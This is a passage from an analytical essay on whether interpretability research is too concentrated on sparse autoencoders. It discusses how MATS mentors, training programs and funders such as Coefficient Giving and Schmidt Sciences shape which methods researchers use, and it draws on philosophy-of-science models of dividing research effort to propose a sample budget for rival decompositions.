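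Leask, Bussmann and Michael Pearce were all fellows when they worked on the canonical units paper, and Nanda and Sharkey were among their co-authors. Joshua Engels was the MATS fellow on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes against standard methods. Nanda, who also co-wrote that paper, had worked on the first Gemma Scope suite, so he was helping to test a method in which he and his employer had invested heavily. He has since called SAEs overrated.

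This is strong evidence that the mentor did not suppress criticism, but weaker evidence that his stream supports a variety of methods. If a mentor has eight fellows who all work on SAEs one year and eight new fellows who all work on monitoring the next, the stream has covered two subjects, but in each year a mistake in the shared approach could affect all eight projects. A field is better protected from such mistakes when people work on rival methods at the same time.

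Nanda's new direction also offers little support for other decompositions. MATS describes him as more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024 and as doing less basic science. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 2026 papers on subjects such as how models reason and how to steer models that recognise when they are being tested. A fellow who wanted to make VPD work on a large model would probably find his stream a worse fit than SAE researchers did in 2024.

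So his change of mind is mostly a change of direction, although the critical papers gave other mentors and funders reasons to support alternatives. The variety at MATS comes mainly from mentors who disagree. In summer 2024, its mentors included Nanda, Sharkey, Shai, and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory. If one changed direction, the others could continue their own work.

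### Other training programs

People also enter the field through ARENA, a course that teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. Unlike MATS, it reaches them before they have chosen a project. Its planned switch to Gemma Scope 2 is sensible, because teachers need a model small enough for students to run and dictionaries that already work, and Google provides both for free. But the switch means that many students will first encounter decomposition through Google's SAEs. They may use something else later, because an exercise is much easier to replace than a research agenda.

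Anthropic's fellowship program is more closely tied to a single lab. Its fellows have invented or improved several methods close to the interests of Anthropic's own team, including natural language autoencoders, the J++ lens and a new kind of SAE. Fellows at a lab can work with its models and most experienced researchers, which few outside programs can offer, but they may have to change direction when the lab does.

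The Iliad Fellowship offers a more mathematical route for people interested in alignment theory. Such programs can support ideas that don't yet have a working tool or an impressive demonstration. They matter more for the variety of methods than their size would suggest, because a single theorist can keep developing an idea with little computing power.

### What Coefficient Giving asked for

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research. In early 2025 it called for proposals in 21 research areas, from jailbreaks to toy models for interpretability, and expected to spend about $40 million over five months.

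One of the areas was "finding feature representations". There, Coefficient Giving described SAEs and related methods as a significant breakthrough, then listed their faults and asked for research that tackled the most basic ones. Applicants had to name the blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning that they planned to address. The suggested projects included:

- looking for features that SAEs miss because a model doesn't represent them as directions
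- looking for features that are active too often for a sparse method to find
- splitting a model's weights instead of its activations

The funder was more likely to support methods that differed substantially from existing ones, and wrote that it wanted to "avoid an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". This concern is close to the worry about monoculture, and the funder has money to address it.

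Other parts of the call gave SAEs some advantages. The funder encouraged applicants with a new technique to compare it with existing ones on suitable parts of SAEBench. The benchmark was built for SAEs, so it may not be obvious how to apply some of its tests to a method that splits weights. Chanin later found several of the benchmark's measures unreliable even for SAEs. For research on monitoring activations, another area of the call, the funder suggested training probes on the outputs of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders.

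The call also favoured practical work. Coefficient Giving starred its favourite areas, which included using white-box techniques (methods that look inside a model) for real tasks but not searching for feature representations. Projects in the starred area had to be compared with the strongest methods that don't look inside the model. This test would be hard to pass with a new decomposition until someone had developed it well enough to use.

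The funder has close ties to MATS. Open Philanthropy donated to MATS in 2024, and MATS has written that funders' enthusiasm for its mentors partly determines how many fellows it can support. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, also mentors at MATS. His fellows may help write a section of a future call, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Mendel used to work at Apollo Research and co-wrote the paper on singular learning theory with Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who later led the work on VPD. These ties could spread one group's preferences through both programs, but here they connect the funder to people who developed an alternative to SAEs.

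### What Schmidt Sciences asked for

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences had a narrower focus, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for interpretability methods that detect or reduce deception by language models. Applicants could request access to its computing resources or money to buy their own. Schmidt Sciences also offered help from software engineers and credits for frontier models.

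As a condition of funding, Schmidt wanted tools that work better than methods without access to a model's weights. It considered probes the best current way to detect deception. It gave "research on SAE objectives that does not evaluate effects on monitoring or steering efficacy" as an example of work it would not fund. This would exclude the many papers that improve an SAE's reconstruction without testing whether it helps with monitoring or steering.

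But the same rule would exclude most work on SAEs' rivals. A team that wanted to run VPD on a larger model would have to show how this helped detect or reduce deception. Even the largest grant might not go far, because it would have to cover several expensive runs as well as wages. Schmidt also doesn't list companies among its eligible institutions, so Goodfire, which leads the work on VPD, would probably need a university or non-profit organisation to apply.

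A second program at Schmidt Sciences, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered up to $5 million per project in 2026. Its aims include explaining why models learn the wrong goals despite safety training, which leaves more room for basic research. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose subjects include interpretability.

Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences therefore did little to entrench SAEs. Their preference for practical results is more concerning, because it matches what Google DeepMind and Anthropic now want from their own teams. A researcher with a promising but impractical decomposition could struggle to get support from either the labs or the funders. Coefficient Giving's unstarred area was an exception, but a call shows only what a funder hoped to receive. We would need a list of its grants to know what it supported.

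### Influence or selection?

Even with a perfect record of mentors and papers, we couldn't tell whether mentors steer their fellows towards a method, since fellows may join an SAE stream because they already want to study SAEs. In that case, the mentor affects who works together but doesn't change the fellows' choice of topic.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS program, and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* Applicants chose streams, and each stream ranked its applicants. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, and MATS multiplied this half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the streams they had chosen. Such an applicant would end up with 8 out of 10 even with full marks for everything. This makes it easier to continue with a familiar subject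 than to switch to a new one, even before a mentor has given any advice.

Fellows also have career reasons to choose a popular method. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Among the interpretability papers from summer 2024, the median dictionary paper had 34 citations and the median paper on other topics had 11. A fellow who noticed this kind of difference might choose SAEs without any encouragement. However, the two most cited of these papers were not about dictionaries. One was about a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and the other was the *Open Problems* review.

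There is also some evidence that Nanda influenced his fellows' choice of method. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability, so they probably hadn't settled on a method beforehand. In Winter 2023–24, candidates took a month-long course before he made his final choices, which gave them time to learn what he valued and a reason to propose it.

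MATS could separate the two effects by comparing applicants who just got into a stream with those who just missed out. These groups should have similar skills and interests. Suppose that 40 of 50 people who narrowly got into SAE streams later published work using dictionaries, compared with 30 of 50 who narrowly missed out. The 20-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the program's influence. The 60% rate among those who missed out would reflect what applicants already wanted to do and the method's general popularity. MATS would have to combine several years of data, since each stream accepts only a few people.

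The program already has much of what it needs to compare the methods used by fellows and by applicants it turned down. Its staff have matched 584 records of former fellows' publications with application data, but they used the data to predict whether fellows would publish, not which methods they would use. Staff would also need to record the method in each paper and find the later papers of applicants who were turned down. The comparison would be more precise if they asked applicants, before any contact with a mentor, which method they hoped to use.

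Nanda's change of mind offers a second test. If his earlier fellows kept using SAEs while his new ones worked on other things, his current agenda probably shapes what fellows do during the program. If his earlier fellows left SAEs at the same time as he did, they may have been following him or responding to the same experiments. Comparing them with researchers who never worked with him could help separate these explanations, because those researchers saw the same published results without his advice.

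Funders could study their own influence by recording the methods in every proposal they receive. If 70% of the interpretability proposals use SAEs but only 30% of the grants do, the funder has favored other methods. If both shares are 70%, the grants match what applicants proposed, but the funder may still have influenced those proposals, because researchers read the call before they decide what to propose.

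## How to divide effort among rival decompositions

Funders and mentors influence how many people work on each decomposition, but nobody yet knows which will turn out best. Since about 1990, philosophers have used mathematical models borrowed from economics to study how a scientific community should divide its researchers in this situation. The models give some support for continuing work on a few rivals alongside the leading method. The case is strongest when the rivals don't share the leading method's flaws and each has enough money to have a real chance of success.

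### An illustration with ten teams

In this example, which uses invented numbers, ten teams each choose between two decomposition methods, A and B. If n teams choose a method, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ) for B. One way to read these formulas is that A has a 60% chance of being a sound idea, B has a 30% chance, and each team has a 30% chance of making a sound idea work. Suppose for now that A's soundness is independent of B's.

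If all ten teams choose A, the chance of success is 0.58. With seven teams on A and three on B, A's chance is 0.55 and B's is 0.20, so the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.55)(1 − 0.20) = 0.64

No other split does better. The last three teams would add only 0.03 to A's chance of success, because if A is sound, the other seven will probably make it work without them.

But a team that picks the method most likely to succeed will pick A, and so will everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces this worry to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wondered whether a desire for fame and fortune might help by drawing some scientists away from the dominant line of research.

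It does help in the illustration. Suppose a successful method brings one unit of credit, which the teams working on it share equally. When all ten teams are on A, each can expect 0.058, while a team that moves to B alone can expect 0.09. A second team also gains by moving (0.077 instead of 0.064), but a third would lose (0.066 instead of 0.071). The teams therefore settle with eight on A and two on B, which gives a 0.63 chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

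Scientists often compete under the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule allocates effort especially well when a second success would bring society little extra benefit.

Now suppose A relies on dictionaries that anyone can download for free, while a team that chooses B must first build its own tools, which lowers its payoff by 0.04. The first team to move to B would get 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, less than the 0.058 it gets by staying on A. All ten teams therefore stay on A, and the chance of success falls back to 0.58. If a funder pays for the tools, two teams move to B and the chance returns to 0.63.

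Covering the cost for both teams takes 0.08 and raises the chance of success by only 0.049, so it's worthwhile only if the funder values a success at more than 1.6 times the credit that the teams receive for it. Building one set of tools that both teams can use is cheaper, at 0.04. A partial grant of 0.01 is enough to move one team and raises the chance by 0.031.

### What teams know about one another

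These results assume that every team knows what the others are doing and how likely each method is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed both assumptions. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance, which represented how far they communicated.

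With full information, most of the scientists worked on the harder project, as they should have. When they could see only half of the maximum distance, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than about 30% of it, nobody chose the harder one. Scientists who can't see how many others are working on a popular project overestimate how much they would add to it. The same can happen with ten teams. A team that knew of no others would expect 0.18 from A and 0.09 from B, and it would have to know of at least five other teams on A before B looked better.

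This problem may be mild in interpretability. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that people in a small, close-knit field can know what everyone is working on, as they did in the race to find the structure of DNA. Interpretability is fairly small, and many of its researchers have met through MATS or at a few companies, although those companies don't announce everything they do.

The success chances are a more serious problem. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a figure such as 0.6 could be a fact about a project. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, had no chance of explaining combustion correctly. The figure is better understood as a bet, and different people will bet differently. When the 500 simulated scientists disagreed about how hard the projects were, up to 12% chose the wrong one, which was always the easier. With only 50 scientists, about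 17% wrongly chose the harder project. A field with a few dozen teams may therefore not put too much effort into the easier option.

A funder who can't estimate B's chance of being sound can still check how much the estimate matters. If the chance is only 10%, the best split in the illustration is nine and one, but that split raises the chance of success by less than 0.01. The case for supporting a rival therefore depends on having some reason to think it might work.

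Competition for credit also leaves useful work undone. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the defence of the priority rule assumes that findings will replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking. Retraining a dictionary from another seed costs little in computing, but a paper reporting that the same latents came back would probably earn little credit, so somebody has to fund such checks directly.

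### Methods that fail together

The gain from splitting the teams also depends on whether B can succeed when A fails. The table keeps the same formulas for A and B and changes only how A's soundness relates to B's.

| Teams on A and B | Independent | B is sound only if A is | At most one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
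| 6 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

If B is sound only when A is, every team that moves to B lowers the chance of success, because any flaw that makes A unsound also makes B unsound. Two SAE designs are a likely example, so funding even ten kinds of SAE would provide little protection against a shared flaw. At the other extreme, where at most one method can be sound, splitting effort is worth much more than when the methods are independent. The dispute over superposition is a little like this, though neurons and dictionaries could both prove useful.

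Researchers could judge how closely two methods are related by checking whether they make the same mistakes, but the answer will depend on which other methods are included in the comparison. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed this for the outputs of AI models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they analysed only the 40 random forests, the forests' shared errors seemed to come from difficult cases. The forests' tendency to err together became visible only after the researchers added other types of model, which disagreed with the forests on some of those cases.

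The same problem exists in research methods, although their study wasn't about them. If five SAE designs all miss a feature, researchers might decide that the feature is hard to find. If a weight decomposition then finds it easily, the SAEs probably all missed it for the same reason. A comparison of decompositions therefore needs at least one method that isn't an SAE.

### Early agreement

Fields can also narrow because researchers agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model that *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains using doctors and drugs. An old drug works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, and then updates it using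 their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

The doctors learn about the new drug only while someone is prescribing it. If everyone shares results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to stop prescribing it, and then they get no more evidence to correct the mistake. If each doctor talks to only two others, someone is more likely to keep trying the drug. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often.

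Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage soon disappears as the problem gets easier. With six doctors and a new drug that works for 51% of patients, the less connected group was right only about 2 percentage points more often, and at 53% there was no difference. The advantage was largest with few researchers, small batches of data and small differences between the options. Comparisons of decompositions can be similar, since few teams make them and many of the benchmarks are noisy. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication a poor recommendation, because a community has better ways to keep exploring. Asking Google to withhold its dictionaries would be a bad way to encourage rivals.

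Zollman's best-known historical example now looks weaker too. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Later writers blamed his study for delaying the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined publications from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Its earlier supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and other scientists couldn't reproduce their results. Radomski and colleagues suspect that clear historical cases of harm from too much communication are hard to find.

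The idea that survives is transient diversity, a period in which a community tests several options in parallel before it settles on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which scientists are slow to abandon their current theory and a fully connected community does better than a sparse one. It also describes a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists can test the option that looks worse but tend to leave this to others, so the community explores too little. A funder can correct this by paying some people to keep exploring, without withholding information from anyone.

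### Followers and mavericks

Researchers also choose how far to move from existing work. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented possible approaches to a topic as squares on a map with two hills, where height stood for the importance of what an approach would reveal. "Followers" moved towards the best nearby approach that someone had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided approaches that others had tried.

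In their simulations, 200 followers found both peaks only 12% of the time, while ten mavericks did so 99% of the time. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of important approaches explored from 17% to 28%. Mavericks added more when there were more followers, which suggests they also helped followers out of dead ends.

These numbers should be treated with caution because the program had a coding error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson also argue that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy (*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*). Thoma (2015) built an alternative model in which a mixture of explorers and followers does best (*The epistemic division of labor revisited*). According to the encyclopedia, this holds only if scientists can change approach fairly easily and know enough about what others are doing.

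Interpretability researchers can often meet these conditions. Several former MATS fellows moved from SAEs to rival methods, and most results are public. Switching is harder when the new method needs far more computing power, so a grant that pays for it would support the rival method and also make it easier for researchers to switch.

A funder can't use any of these models to work out what share of its money VPD should get. The philosopher Šešelja argues that highly idealised simulations usually show what could happen, without establishing that it happens in real communities. The models are mainly useful here for identifying what a funder should find out, such as whether two methods share a flaw.

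### Evidence from other sciences

Studies of real fields give some evidence that leading scientists can discourage rivals. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. Collaborators of the dead scientists published less in those scientists' fields, while people who had never worked with the scientists published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were more likely than others to be highly cited.

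This suggests that some outsiders had stayed away while the leader was alive, even though they had something to contribute. It doesn't show that leaders deliberately blocked them. Interpretability may also differ from the life sciences, because Nanda himself helped criticise SAEs. If outsiders begin publishing new decompositions now that he has moved on, that would suggest the same effect.

Research on grant sizes modestly supports spreading money across more grants. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found that larger grants to Canadian researchers produced less publication impact per dollar. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed 20 years of such studies in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* and found substantial evidence that returns flatten or diminish as grants grow. But these studies mostly measure papers and citations. Ten small grants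 for SAE research would spread the money without adding a second method. A small grant may also achieve nothing if the method it funds needs expensive training runs.

### Public computing and activation stores

The simplest way to lower the entry cost for rival decompositions is to give researchers computing time that they can use for any method. The benefit depends on whether outsiders can use that time efficiently, so a program should pay for engineers as well as processors.

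A public store of activations makes more sense for models that few people can run than for smaller ones. Rerunning a 27-billion-parameter model costs far less than storing its activations for a month. Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $660 a month to keep, while collecting them again would take about $1,400 of processor time and a lot of engineering. Because moving so much data is slow, the host should let researchers run their programs where the data is stored.

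The main weakness is that stored activations help people who train dictionaries more than anyone else. VPD requires the weights and running the model with parts removed, so recorded activations are of little use. In the illustration, the store would make A even easier to start and leave B as hard to start as before.

### Several dictionaries for one shared model

Researchers could agree on one open model and train many dictionaries for it. Training three SAE designs with five seeds each on a billion tokens, for every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, would take about 3,400 H100-hours, or $10,000. A group that uses its processors as inefficiently as some outside groups do might pay $50,000. Anyone who found an interesting latent could then report how many of that layer's 15 dictionaries contained it.

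This would solve the problem that Romero describes, because one team would do the checking for everyone. It would not expose a flaw that all 15 dictionaries share, and it might make SAEs even more attractive to newcomers. The same project should therefore publish descriptions of the model's neurons and, when possible, a decomposition of some of its weights. If everyone studies one model, though, the findings may not apply to others. A second, smaller model from another developer would be a sensible check.

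### Money reserved for other methods

A funder could set aside a fixed amount for methods that don't use learned dictionaries. Coefficient Giving has already invited such proposals, but without a reserve, they could all lose to more polished SAE projects. Most of the reserve would go to wages.

It is hard to decide what counts as a rival to SAEs. VPD also learns its parts by training, and Cao and colleagues' weight decomposition uses an encoder much like an SAE's. If the rule depends on the name of the method, applicants will rename their methods. It would be better to ask applicants what would have to be true of a network for their method to fail and SAEs to succeed, and for the reverse. An applicant who can't answer is probably offering a variation on SAEs.

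The reserve should also have an end date. Supporting several methods is useful while the evidence is weak, but continuing to support one that has failed fair tests wastes people's time. Two years may be enough to find out whether VPD works on a model with a few billion parameters, though not whether it will ever work on a frontier model.

### Tests that assume no decomposition

A fairer test than SAEBench would measure something any method could provide. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. They don't refer to latents, neurons or any other kind of part in this definition.

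In a test built on this definition, the organisers might give every team the same network and a fixed computing budget. Each team would study the network, then predict, before seeing any results, which unusual inputs will make it fail or how its answers will change after a specified edit to its weights. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists is an example. The organisers would also include a team that can only query the network, to find out how much looking inside adds.

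Designing the test would take perhaps two people a full year, and running it would take much less time. The test would have at least two weaknesses. The organisers would know the right answers for small networks with planted behaviours, but these networks may not resemble large natural ones. Teams may also learn to predict well without understanding much, so the organisers would have to keep writing new questions. The test could still provide evidence on whether methods fail on the same questions, if the organisers published each team's answer to each question and not just total scores.

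### Mentor places spread by method

A mentorship program can change which methods newcomers learn, at little extra cost, by giving some of its existing places to mentors who work on rival methods. It would have to classify its projects by method. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations within the field, including pragmatic, ambitious and developmental interpretability, but these mostly differ in their goals, so a program with equal numbers of projects in each could still have SAE projects in all six.

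A strict quota could bring in weak mentors, because few people are experienced in the rarer methods. MATS takes a more flexible approach and accepts some lower-rated mentors for variety. The program could also give fellows larger computing allowances when their method needs them.

### Outside training on closed models

None of these measures covers closed models, even though concern about such models motivates much of the field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) lists this mismatch among the barriers to practical impact. Outsiders could send training code to a developer, which would run it on its own machines and return measurements such as the share of latents that reappear when training is repeated with a new seed. Outsiders could also work inside the company, as OpenAI's assessors do.

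The computing would cost little by a developer's standards. Staff time and security would cost more, because the text that activates a latent can reveal private training data. Giving outsiders access is the only one of the six measures that would let someone other than the developer check a claim about a closed model's latents, but the developer chooses who gets in and what they can publish. A funder can't buy this access, but it could pay the outsiders' wages so that they don't also depend on the company for money. The outsiders should run at least one method other than an SAE while they have access.

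### A sample budget

The table shows one way a funder might spend $3 million over two years, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on its 2025 call. The budget is based on assumed costs of $200,000 a year for each researcher or engineer and $100,000 for each six-month mentorship place, including about $50,000 for computing.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two teams of two people for two years, on methods outside the SAE family | $1,600,000 |
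| Computing for those teams | $240,000 |
| Tests that assume no decomposition: two people for a year, plus $50,000 of computing | $450,000 |
| Four mentorship places on rival methods | $400,000 |
| Fifteen dictionary suites for one model: an engineer for a year, plus $50,000 of computing | $250,000 |
| Computing credits for any method, and a small activation store | $60,000 |
| Total | $3,000,000 |

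Computing and storage account for only about a fifth of the total. If VPD's cost grows in proportion to model size, a run on a 2-billion-parameter model would cost about $4,500. The second line would then pay for 25 such runs, plus two on a 27-billion-parameter model. The team should start with the smaller model, which is already 30 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

The largest uncertainty is whether there are four suitable people who aren't already working on rival decompositions. If the grant only moved people already doing this work from Goodfire to a university, the field would gain some independence but little extra work. In that case, the funder should spend more on mentorship places first.

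### Would spreading the money starve every method?

Moving only a few teams to method B could be worse than moving none. In the illustration, the first team on a method adds the most, which makes splitting look attractive. Suppose instead that B's first two teams have to spend all their time building tools, so only the third and later teams have any chance of making B work. Moving two teams to B then lowers the overall chance of success from 0.58 to 0.57, while moving four raises it to 0.60.

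This is a good argument for funding one or two rivals well instead of dividing a reserve among ten, which is why the budget has two teams with long contracts. It is a much weaker argument for putting everything into SAEs, which already have tools, trained people and several large suites. The evidence on diminishing returns applies most clearly to methods that are already well funded.

### Shared tools and cumulative work

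Another objection is that science advances faster when everyone uses the same tools. Researchers can compare results, beginners can start quickly, and nobody has to repeat expensive work. Gemma Scope brought all these benefits, and critics of SAEs relied on it too.

Better tools for one method can strengthen the case for supporting another. Suppose free dictionaries raise each team's chance of making A work from 30% to 40%, if A is sound. Fewer teams can then do the same job on A, so the best split changes from seven on A and three on B to six and four, with a 0.67 chance of success. If all ten stay on A, the chance is only 0.60, because the dictionaries don't help if A is unsound. Teams that share credit won't make this change by themselves. They still settle at eight on A and two on B even if a funder pays B's entry cost.

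Much of the benefit of sharing also comes from things that don't depend on a decomposition, such as a common model, common test questions and software for reading activations. Researchers can standardise these while disagreeing about how to decompose the network.

### If practical tests decide

The last objection is that the choice of decomposition hardly matters if funders judge every method by its practical results. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field most needs better evaluation criteria, and that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it enables. A finding that leads to a successful intervention is also less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods. For tasks that involve this kind of control, a developer may not need any decomposition.

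But practical success can favour the wrong theory for a long time. Doctors who believed that acid caused ulcers had treatments that helped. According to Radomski and colleagues, cutting the nerve that controls acid remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. A funder who judged theories by how well patients did would have kept backing the acid theory, and patients would have kept having surgery for ulcers caused by an infection.

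Like DeepMind's proxy tasks, practical tests favour methods that already work on large models. Orgad and colleagues themselves call exploratory work essential and don't ask all research to produce immediate results. A funder could reasonably apply practical tests to SAEs, which have had years of investment, and judge younger methods by whether their predictions about small networks are correct.
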